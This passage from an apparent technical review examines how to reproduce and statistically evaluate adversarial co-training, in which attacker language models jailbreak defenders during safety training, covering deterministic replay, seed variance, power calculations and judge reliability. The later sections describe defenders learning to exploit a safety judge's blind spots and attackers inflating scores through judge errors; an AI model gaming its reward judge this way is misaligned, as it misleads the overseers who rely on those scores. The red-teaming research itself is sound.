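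That result required deterministic weight updates as well as repeatable text generation. Among other changes, the developers replaced version 3 of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, with version 2. At the time, the method worked only for models that use all their parameters for every token, and only on one or two GPUs per model. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM now offers something similar. Its documentation page *Reproducibility* lists the settings for repeating a reinforcement learning experiment bit for bit, using a model with half a billion parameters as an example.

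Larger models have to run on several GPUs, and the rounding then depends on how many share the work. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) proposes kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed tree, so that the rounding no longer depends on the number of GPUs. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the forward pass, which turns text into probabilities, reached at most 36% of normal throughput with these kernels. Another system that forces every program into one agreed order reduced training throughput by up to 91%.

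Zhu and colleagues' own system, UniMatch, lets each program add numbers in its own order. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so nothing has to be added across GPUs. Elsewhere, the system converts the values to integers, whose sum is the same in any order. A training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with unmodified software. UniMatch alone does not make a run exactly repeatable, because it guarantees identical results only for the forward pass. For the backward pass, which computes the weight updates, it keeps FlashAttention 3, the component that LMSYS had to replace.

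### What an exact replay proves

If the replay produces the same texts and final weights, the recorded recipe produced that defender, and nobody added or removed attacks along the way. Identical curves are weaker evidence, because each point on a curve summarises many numbers. Comparing hashes of the texts and checkpoints is stricter and takes little computation. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents.

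A match does not show that the recipe would work with another seed, because the replay repeats the run's good luck and the judge's mistakes.

When a replay fails, one token or weight differs from the original run, and then almost everything after it differs too. The difference alone does not show whether the cause was a harmless software update or an undisclosed change to the data. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes the same problem in debugging large training runs. Developers often compare the loss and similar aggregate metrics from two runs, but these are noisy and reveal little about why the runs diverged. The paper proposes aligning the runs bitwise instead.

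Replay takes at least as much computing time as the stretch of training it repeats, plus the slowdown from deterministic software. If text generation takes 60% of a run's time, slowing generation by 34% adds about 20% to the total. Exact replay has to be planned before the original run, which must also use the slower deterministic software, because nobody can recover the particular rounding errors of a run on ordinary software afterwards.

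### Retraining on the log

This method does not need identical arithmetic. The team has to keep every attack that the defender trained on, the harmless prompts mixed in with them, and the order of both. For prompt injections, it also has to keep the surrounding conversation and files. The judge has to be available to score the new defender's responses. This method works poorly for multi-turn attacks, because the recorded follow-up messages were written in reply to responses that the new defender may never give.

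A team that already has the attacks can save training time by leaving out the attacker. The saving would be roughly 31%, judging by the extra time self-play took Liu and colleagues. It should be much larger for a system like GPT-Red, where the attacker queries the defender many times to produce one attack.

The new defender may learn less from these attacks than the original did. The original attacker chose them because they worked on a particular defender at a particular step, and the new defender will have somewhat different weaknesses by then. In GRPO, a group of responses teaches the defender something only if their scores differ. Suppose the judge gives only pass or fail, the defender fails on an attack with probability p, and the program samples G responses. The chance of getting both outcomes in the group is

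1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With four responses per attack, as in DACE, the chance that the defender succeeds on some and fails on others is about 88% when it fails half the time, but only 19% when it fails 5% of the time. A live attacker has an incentive to move on from attacks that have stopped working, while replaying a log keeps repeating them.

OpenAI saw this kind of specialisation in an early version of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained it against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight, where they did not always work. The team also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against other GPT versions, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. How much a defender can learn from an old log therefore depends partly on how robust the defender already is.

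Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest how much a live attacker can gain by adapting. One of their 14-billion-parameter attackers writes a single prompt without seeing any response, so testing it on a new model is much like replaying recorded attacks. It succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench objectives against GPT-4.1, the model it was trained against, but on only 61.0 to 68.5% against three other models. The success rate of another attacker, which reads each response before writing its next prompt, fell less, from 91.0% to between 82.0 and 88.5%. This is only a rough guide because the four targets differed in robustness.

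A defender can learn a lot from attacks aimed at other models, as GPT-5.6 did from GPT-Red's. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on stronger attacks that it had held back, and on whole datasets and domains that it had left out of training. Robustness rose above 50% in every case and reached 89% in the best one. Wallace and colleagues do not compare this with training against an attacker that learned alongside GPT-5.6, so it is unknown how much robustness, if any, is lost by using attacks aimed at other models.

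### Live attackers compared with frozen ones

Three teams have compared an attacker that learns during training to a fixed alternative. Wallace and colleagues did so in a smaller experiment on the IH-Challenge tasks. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also query the defender and refine its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. They then measured the defenders' resistance to direct prompt injections from separate tests. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, but the paper shows this comparison only in a chart and gives no exact figures in the text.

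Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on static datasets of attacks. The figures below come from the versions without extra conversational training, where self-play had a larger advantage than in the versions described earlier. Paulus and colleagues kept AdvGame's attacker but trained it only to write in the correct format, so it never became better at attacking.

| Study and defender | Attacks during training | ASR on HarmBench | ASR on WildJailbreak | ASR on DAN |
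|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Static datasets | 8.3% | 51.4% | 12.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Attacker that learns | 4.6% | 27.2% | 4.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Attacker that does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Attacker that learns | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

In all three studies, the defender did better when trained against an attacker that learned. Liu and colleagues' training curves show that the defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, but it did worse than the self-play defender on the jailbreak tests above. The team attributes this to overfitting.

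But none of these experiments is a clean test of retraining on a complete log, because none gave the comparison defender the recorded attacks of an attacker that had learned. OpenAI's frozen attackers never improved through training, and one of them could still adapt to the current defender by querying it. Liu and colleagues' static attacks did not come from a co-training run, so they may have differed from the live attacks in style and variety as well as in being fixed. Paulus and colleagues' frozen attacker kept writing new prompts throughout the run. These comparisons show the value of having a trained attacker somewhere in the process, but not whether it has to be present while the second defender learns.

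A cleaner experiment would save every attack from one co-training run and train a new defender on them in the original order, with the same starting weights, judge and number of updates. The team would then test this defender and one from a fresh rerun on attacks from outside both runs. The comparison would need several runs of each kind.

If the retrained defender is about as robust as the original, the log contains enough to reproduce the result, though the recipe might not generate equally good attacks a second time. A failure would probably look like Liu and colleagues' static training, with the defender soon resisting nearly every logged attack but staying weak against others. Missing log entries could produce the same pattern. The team can check the log's accuracy by running the logged attacks against the original defender's checkpoints and comparing the success rates with the recorded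 ones, but this won't detect attacks that were left out.

### A fresh rerun

A fresh rerun needs only the recipe, but the recipe has to be complete. AdvGame shows how easily a small ambiguity can get in the way. It generates training text from a moving average of the model's weights, which Paulus and colleagues define as

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current model,

with γ set to 0.95. Read literally, the current model supplies 95% of each new average. But they also call γ a decay rate, which usually means the share kept from the old average, and then the current model would supply only 5%. Their code is public and should settle the question, but a team working from the paper alone could easily run a different recipe. The choice could matter a great deal. Without the moving average, ASR on WildJailbreak was 49.5% instead of 8.5%.

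A fresh rerun takes about as much compute as the original. AdvGame's runs used 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 GPU-hours. A fresh rerun is the only one of the three methods that tests whether the recipe can produce good attacks again. A match is evidence that the first result was not luck. A rerun can fail because training breaks down, or because training finishes normally but the defender's scores fall outside the range that the team set in advance.

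### The disagreement over GRPO

Researchers disagree on whether co-training with GRPO breaks down. When Paulus and colleagues tried it in AdvGame, the rewards fluctuated sharply, especially the defender's, and performance on validation prompts declined. They had much better results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the judge's choice between two responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues later trained stably with GRPO in AdvGRPO.

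AdvGame's DPO and GRPO versions differed in more than the algorithm. In the GRPO version, the judge scored each response separately. When Paulus and colleagues made the judge do the same in the DPO version, or removed the moving average, much of DPO's advantage disappeared.

| AdvGame version, Qwen2.5-7B | ASR on HarmBench | ASR on WildJailbreak | ASR on DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
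| DPO, each response scored alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

GRPO did better than both weakened versions of DPO on WildJailbreak and worse than both on DAN. These results do not show that GRPO caused the problem, and Paulus and colleagues say that better settings or a better reward might improve GRPO.

AdvGRPO changed both the schedule and the rewards. It trains the attacker first, then alternates between the two models every ten steps. It also scores several qualities separately and normalises each score before combining them, so that no single score dominates. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested these changes by undoing them one at a time, with three seeds for each version. They replaced the separate normalisation with an ordinary weighted sum, shortened the turns to one step, or started with an untrained attacker.

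Every version trained stably, so no single one of these changes was necessary for stability. Any two of them may still be enough. The changes did affect how safe the defender became and how much that varied. With the full recipe, ASR on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% (standard deviation 5.4 points across seeds). It averaged 30.4% (14.9 points) with the weighted sum and 32.1% (16.9 points) with an untrained attacker. A team that ran one of these weaker versions only once could get a good defender or a poor one without any sign of instability.

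The two teams also use different evidence for stability. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely mainly on the defender remaining helpful on harmless prompts, while Paulus and colleagues look at swings in both models' rewards. AdvGRPO's own team reports that its rewards also fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps. Anyone who reruns either recipe should decide beforehand what counts as a breakdown, such as a drop of a set size in the defender's validation reward that lasts a set number of steps.

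Rounding might also have contributed. Reinforcement learning systems often generate text with one program and calculate updates with another, as AdvGame does, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this mismatch was enough to make training collapse. A 30-billion-parameter model training on mathematics with ordinary software peaked near step 220, and its accuracy on a competition test then fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. When the same recipe was run with UniMatch, the model kept improving. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse, which it prevented either by correcting for the mismatch or by removing it. Neither experiment involved an attacker, so the mismatch is only a possible explanation for AdvGame's trouble. Repeating AdvGame's GRPO version with matched probabilities would test it.

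### What counts as the same result

Even if a fresh rerun finishes normally and the new defender has about the same ASR as the original, the two may fail on different attacks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this for ordinary safety training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 25 data recipes, each a pretraining dataset with its own filtering and mixing, and three models per recipe that differed only in the pretraining seed. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters each.

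Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier recorded how often the model failed to refuse. For each pair of models, the team calculated the correlation r between their failure rates across the prompts. Twenty answers give a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the team divided r by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's failure rates are between two halves of its answers.

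| What the two models have in common | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, in separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

The lowest value is still high because all models tend to refuse blunt requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. A correlation of 0.8 between an original defender and its replication would be weak evidence of a match, since models with different pretraining data have correlations almost that high.

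Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from the same seed, with the same starting weights and order of data. The correlation of 0.844 was barely above the 0.814 for models that shared only that run's data. The two reruns also shared hardware and software, yet the correlation between them was only 0.851. Over a whole pretraining run, uncontrolled differences in GPU arithmetic changed the model's weaknesses almost as much as choosing a new seed.

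Which attacks work best can depend on the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by their success on each model. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases within a pretraining run and 25.3% across runs.

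Average failure rates depended more on the data recipe, which accounted for about 49% of the variation between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though all three estimates are uncertain. Testing one model per recipe was still a poor way to compare recipes, because the resulting ranking of two recipes disagreed with the ranking from all six models of each in 23.4% of cases.

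The evidence that pretraining runs differ in this way is fairly strong for small models. The gap between models from the same run and models from different runs appeared with all 25 data recipes. For one recipe, the team also found the gap at 150 million and 300 million parameters and with a second set of safety data. The classifier missed many refusals, but human labels on responses from four models showed a similar gap. It is unknown whether the gap persists in much larger models.

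All these models learned from fixed safety data, so the study does not measure co-training. A team that reruns a co-training recipe normally starts from the same pretrained defender, which makes 0.984 the closest comparison. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, while a fresh co-training run changes the examples themselves, so the correlation between co-training runs is likely to be lower. To measure this, a team could co-train several defenders from one starting model, changing only the seed, and test them on a fixed set of prompts. If the correlation stayed near 0.98, attacks found on one defender would be good evidence about the others. If it fell towards 0.8, each new defender would need its own search for weaknesses, even if its average ASR matched the published figure.

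## How many runs to do and how to report them

One rerun can support a published result, but showing that one recipe is better than another takes several runs of each, because two runs of the same recipe can differ more than the two recipes do on average. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem years before anyone co-trained language models.

### What earlier reinforcement learning found

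Henderson, Islam and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, 2018) trained a simulated running animal ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test found the difference significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split doesn't show how often such a difference would appear. Still, many papers at the time ranked algorithms on five runs or fewer.

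*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) collected 100 runs of several algorithms on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small sets from them to see what a paper with only a handful of runs might have reported. The scores from these small sets varied enough to change the conclusions. The paper recommends reporting an interval, calculated with a bootstrap, instead of a single number. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of those averages forms the interval. The paper also recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean.

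With three runs, a 95% bootstrap interval contains the true median only 75% of the time. The bootstrap draws the lowest run three times in a row with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest run. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. It misses the true median when all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in four.

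The interquartile mean may also drop the one run that produced an unusually weak defender, which is the run a developer most needs to know about. Safety tests also differ greatly in difficulty. The full AdvGRPO recipe averages an ASR of 1.9% on WildGuardTest and 22.9% on DAN, so taking the interquartile mean of pooled raw scores would mostly remove the easiest and hardest tests. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each game's scores to human performance, but ASR has no obvious equivalent to human performance.

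Papers on safety training for language models from 2025 and 2026 often report one to three runs. Yu and colleagues base DACE's main tables on one run per model and report three seeds for one of the models in an appendix. Bullwinkel and colleagues use three seeds to test AdvGRPO's components, but their main comparison gives one figure per method with no measure of spread. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) averages three seeds in one set of experiments and uses a single seed in another to save computing time. The two co-training papers, on DACE and AdvGRPO, also copy results for competing methods from earlier publications, so their main tables may often compare one run with one run.

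Fewer runs may be enough, because every run of a co-training recipe normally starts from the same pretrained model, whereas the simulated animal of 2018 learned from random starting weights. But results can still vary widely between runs.

### Variation between runs and variation between answers

A measured ASR can vary for two separate reasons. Training again produces a different defender, and testing the same defender again can produce different answers. Suppose a team does R runs and collects m answers from each defender. The variance of the average ASR is

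σ_run² / R + σ_answer² / (R × m).

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the defenders' true ASRs, and σ_answer is the standard deviation of a single verdict, which counts as 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. If the ASR is p, σ_answer² is at most p(1 − p). The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which measures how far the team's average is likely to be from the average over infinitely many runs.

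More test answers reduce only the second term. On WildJailbreak, the full AdvGRPO recipe had a mean ASR of 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across seeds. Yu and colleagues use 2,000 prompts for this test. If Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same number, randomness in the answers would contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 5.3 points for training. These values give the following standard errors.

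| Runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error of the average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.9 points |

Asking one defender ten times as many questions barely reduces the standard error. Dividing the original 2,000 answers among ten defenders cuts it by almost two thirds, but requires nine more training runs.

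A longer test would be worthwhile, though, for a recipe whose runs agree closely. At DACE's average ASR of 6.9%, randomness in the answers alone could produce a spread of up to 0.6 points, and the spread across seeds was only 0.7. The formula also leaves out the choice of prompts. If every run is tested on the same unrepresentative set, all the results shift together, and adding runs won't reveal the error.

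The figure after a "±" may describe only one of these sources. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports an average ASR of 98.6 ± 1.1% over five seeds, but explains that the attack generator was trained once and only the sampling from it varied. The spread therefore doesn't measure how much the result would change if the generator were trained again. A paper should state what each seed changed.

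### Three seeds of AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that normalising each reward separately is especially important for safety. Their evidence is the average ASR of 30.4% (standard deviation 14.9 points) with an ordinary weighted sum, against 21.8% (5.4 points) for the full recipe. With three runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(5.4²/3 + 14.9²/3) ≈ 9.15 points.

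The difference of 8.6 points is therefore about 0.9 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval that allows for the small number of runs is about −24 to +41 points, so separate normalisation may help a great deal or do nothing.

A power calculation estimates how many runs would settle the matter. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference d, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

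n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d².

With d = 8.6 and the two standard deviations above, n is 27, or 54 runs altogether. If each run used 768 GPU-hours, as AdvGame's longest did, the experiment would need about 41,000. The team could get about the same power from 44 runs by doing 12 of the full recipe and 32 of the other version, whose results vary more. If the real difference were half as large, either plan would need four times as many runs.

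These numbers are rough, because three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For the full recipe, the estimate is 5.4 points and the interval is 2.8 to 34. The number of runs needed, estimated at 27, could therefore be as low as seven or higher than any team would attempt.

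The same uncertainty weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that the full recipe is the most consistent across seeds. The measured spreads were 14.9 and 5.4 points. If both versions truly had the same spread, samples of three would give spreads that differ by at least this ratio, in one direction or the other, about 23% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three components in turn and measured ASR on four tests, which gives twelve comparisons with the full recipe. None of the differences exceeds two standard errors, and with three runs per version a difference typically has to reach about three to be statistically significant. Removing a component did raise the average ASR in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it level in the other, which favours the full recipe. But this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all twelve comparisons use the same three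 runs of the full recipe. If those runs happened to go well, every other version would look worse.

Their main results have the same problem. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker had an ASR of 21.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 31.7% for one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. The team infers that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 7.6 points, so this 10.5-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The inference is plausible, since defenders in the component test also did worse when the attacker started untrained, but neither result establishes it.

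### Three seeds of DACE and MAGIC

Three runs can be enough when the difference between methods is large and results vary little between runs. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on three seeds. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rates were 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% for DACE, and 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% for MAGIC. The means are 6.9% and 19.7%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.6 points. The difference is about 13 standard errors, and its 95% interval is roughly 10 to 16 points.

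| Comparison, three runs each | Averages | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, full recipe and weighted sum: ASR on WildJailbreak | 21.8% and 30.4% | 8.6 points | 9.15 points | 0.9 |
| DACE and MAGIC: ASR on WildJailbreak | 6.9% and 19.7% | 12.8 points | 0.98 points | 13 |
| DACE and MAGIC: win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness | 36.0% and 33.2% | 2.8 points | 0.76 points | 3.7 |
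| DACE and MAGIC: harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94.1% and 94.2% | under 0.1 points | 0.31 points | 0.1 |

The team rightly treats the last row as a tie. But its claim that the main safety margins are "one to two orders of magnitude larger than the seed spread" is too strong. The team measures spread by the larger of the two standard deviations, and the four margins it lists are between 3 and 10 times that size.

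The figure of 13 standard errors also assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check this. A test that uses only the ranking of the runs avoids this assumption. If the two methods were equivalent, all three DACE runs would beat all three MAGIC runs one time in 20, and the reverse would happen equally often. A two-sided ranking test therefore cannot give a p-value below 10%, however wide the gap. With four runs of each method, the lowest possible p-value falls to 3%, which is a good reason to do a fourth.

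The comparison also has limits unrelated to the number of runs. One of the three MAGIC results is the published one, and Yu and colleagues produced the other two. They did not repeat either method on their other two models. The scores also come from Qwen3Guard, the judge that supplied DACE's reward during training. When GPT-4o judged one run of each method, the ASRs were 25.7% and 26.2%. The results across seeds make it very unlikely that luck in training explains the gap under Qwen3Guard, but they cannot show that the gap exists under another judge.

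The seed results also help interpret DACE's single-run experiments. To explain the 13-point gap, Yu and colleagues added DACE's components to MAGIC one at a time. Replay of old attacks lowered ASR by 2.0 points, the grid of attack categories and styles by 2.8, and the diversity reward by 8.2. If each version varied as much across seeds as MAGIC does, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Chance alone could therefore produce differences about as large as the first two. The version with replay alone scored 17.8%, only slightly better than MAGIC's best seed at 18.1%. The diversity reward's effect is much harder to attribute to chance. Replay appears to matter more once the other components are present, since removing it from full DACE raised ASR from 6.8% to 16.0%.

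AdvGRPO and DACE both train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender with GRPO, but the standard deviation across seeds was 5.4 points in one and 0.7 in the other. The exact ratio is uncertain because each had only three runs, but it would still be unwise to plan an experiment on one recipe using the spread from another.

### Results that changed on repetition

Nguyen and colleagues give a clear example of a ranking that depended on one seed. They study defences that make a released model harder to retrain for harmful purposes, which is a different problem from co-training. They compared their own method, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. After an attacker retrained each protected model, a classifier measured the share of its responses that were harmful. With one seed, RepNoise did better in four of the attack settings. The team then ran two more seeds in the two settings where its lead was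 largest.

| Attack setting | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer retraining | RepNoise | 15.7% | 44.4% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Longer retraining | BECON | 27.5% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6% | 46.2% | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 33.4% |

RepNoise beat BECON on the first seed in both settings and lost on the other two, so running only the first seed would have made it look far better. The averages do not establish that BECON is better, though, because it leads by 6.8 points (about 0.8 standard errors) in the first setting and the two methods are level in the second. The evidence that the methods differ in consistency is stronger. If they had equal spreads and normally distributed results, a ratio of spreads as extreme as the one in the first setting would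 occur only about 2.5% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated only settings where their own method had lost. An unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so repeating only a rival's biggest wins is likely to make the rival look worse. Some of BECON's wins on the first seed might have shrunk too if they had been repeated. A fairer check would repeat every setting, or a random selection.

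*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (Kim, 2026) compares a model trained to write legal arguments that survive an opponent's rebuttal with a model trained the same way but without the opponent. In an early test on 18 cases, the first model's arguments seemed to hold up about 29% better under attack. The advantage disappeared when the test changed to 29 cases, where the first model scored 0.051 and the second 0.058. A separate judge that compared arguments without knowing their source preferred the first model 28 times and the second 29 times, with nine ties.

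Kim blames the small sample for the early result, but if the 29 cases included the original 18, adding cases cannot by itself explain the reversal. The models tied on 28 of the 29 and the first model lost the other, so it could not have been ahead on any subset of those scores. In that case, at least some of the original cases must have scored differently the second time, perhaps because the models wrote new arguments or the opponent wrote new attacks. The difference between the models' averages over the 29 cases came from a single case. The number of cases affects the second term of the variance formula, so a very small test can mislead no matter how many times a team repeats the training.

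Kim repeated the training with two seeds and found small advantages for the model with an opponent, of 0.004 and 0.007 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Two equivalent methods would agree in direction across two seeds half the time, so this agreement is almost no evidence of a benefit. Kim recommends at least five seeds, a main measure chosen in advance and a power calculation. Five runs of each method give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two standard deviations. Five runs would be plenty for a gap like the one between DACE and MAGIC, but far too few for the one in AdvGRPO. A sensible plan is to do four or five runs of each recipe, calculate the spread, and then decide whether the difference of interest is worth more runs.

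A paper should list the result of every run, however many there are, as Yu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues do. Readers can then calculate the spread and see whether one run accounts for most of it. An unlabeled "±" may mean a standard deviation or a standard error, and with three runs the standard error is 42% smaller. The standard deviation also has two common formulas, whose results differ by 18% with three runs.

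### When a team can afford only one run

A single run can support a claim about the defender it produced. If a company releases that defender, its users care about that model's weaknesses, not those of other models the company might have trained. More test answers help here, because σ_run doesn't affect a claim about one fixed model. But no amount of testing on one defender can establish that the method produces robust defenders.

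The team should still give an interval for the test result and say that it covers only the sampling of answers. It should also report how many runs it started, how many it abandoned and how it chose the one it reports. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs, the lowest ASR of three runs is on average about 4.6 points below the true mean, so reporting only the best run can make the training look much more effective than it is. Choosing the best checkpoint can have the same effect, so the team should fix the stopping rule before looking at the test scores.

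If the team wants to draw conclusions about the method, it can estimate the spread with less compute in two ways. It can train a smaller model several times with the same recipe, although the spread may change with model size. It can also save a checkpoint halfway through the main run and finish the run from there with two more seeds. This takes as much compute in total as two full runs and produces three final defenders. Their spread will probably understate the true one because they share the first half of training, and early chance events can determine much of what follows, as with the urns.

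Readers can also use an estimate of the spread to judge a comparison between single runs. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two runs has to exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the usual 5% level. This threshold is about 15 points for a recipe as variable as AdvGRPO and about 4 points for one as variable as MAGIC.

In the largest-scale case, GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues describe one final training run. They measured GPT-Red's attacks over repeated trials, but those trials repeat the test, not the training. The 0.05% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is a claim about one model facing one attacker, so it doesn't need a second training run. The more general claim, that a learning attacker produces a more robust defender than a frozen one, needs repeated runs. OpenAI tested that claim in its smaller experiment on the IH-Challenge tasks, where running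 several seeds for each kind of attacker would take far less compute than training a second GPT-Red.

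## Checking the judge and the noise in the measurements

More training runs can show that a gap between two methods isn't due to chance, but repeating runs doesn't test whether the judge is accurate. If one judge scores every run, its errors affect all of them. These errors matter more in co-training than in an ordinary test because the judge's verdicts also supply the reward.

### How a defender can learn its judge's mistakes

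The reward follows the judge's verdict even when the verdict is wrong. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues give the defender 1 point if the judge, Qwen3Guard, labels its response safe and −1 if it doesn't, then add or subtract 0.5 depending on whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. When the prompt is harmful, a refusal earns 1.5, while a harmful answer earns −1.5 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0.5 if the judge labels it safe. Refusing still earns the highest reward, but if the defender gives four harmful answers to a difficult attack and the judge labels one of them safe, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 1.7 and makes it more likely.

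Even without any such reward, the harmful answers that remain after training can also be mostly ones the judge misses, because training removes the ones it catches. Suppose a defender gives harmful answers to 30% of attacks and the judge misses one in ten of them, for a measured ASR of 27%. If training cuts harmful answers to 12% but the judge now misses nine in ten, the measured ASR is 1.2%. The defender has improved, but much less than its score suggests. Testing it with the same judge won't reveal this, because the judge will miss the same sorts of answer again.

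In an extreme example from school mathematics, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used self-play to train a model on verdicts from a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

A model can only learn to exploit a judge's error if it encounters the error often enough. In one test in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge accepted any mathematical answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One model learned to exploit this after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another version of the model wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the error.

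Errors that follow a pattern are the most likely to spread to new prompts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly learned that answer only for that question. But one strict judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside its training set, the model then refused to give 98% of the former capitals it had been able to name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. The problem did not show up in its overall accuracy or refusal rate.

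A safety judge might similarly lead a defender to refuse a whole harmless topic, or to answer one type of harmful request. This remains a conjecture, because when Yue and Vance tried a refusal task, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

The attacker can exploit the opposite error, where the judge calls a harmless response harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five types of attack. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attack programs refined their prompts. One program sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this program had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for false alarms. A rising attacker reward in co-training may therefore partly reflect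 the judge's mistakes.

### DACE's defender under three judges

Yu and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train DACE's defender and to score it, so they re-scored the same checkpoints with WildGuard and GPT-4o, which they had not used to train DACE or choose its checkpoints. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench test uses 320 plain harmful requests with no attacker, and the WildJailbreak test uses 2,000 adversarial prompts.

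| Defender | Judge during training | HarmBench ASR, Qwen3Guard | HarmBench ASR, GPT-4o | WildJailbreak ASR, Qwen3Guard | WildJailbreak ASR, WildGuard | WildJailbreak ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 25.0% | 25.6% | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 4.7% | 19.4% | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 1.9% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
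| DACE | Qwen3Guard | 0.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

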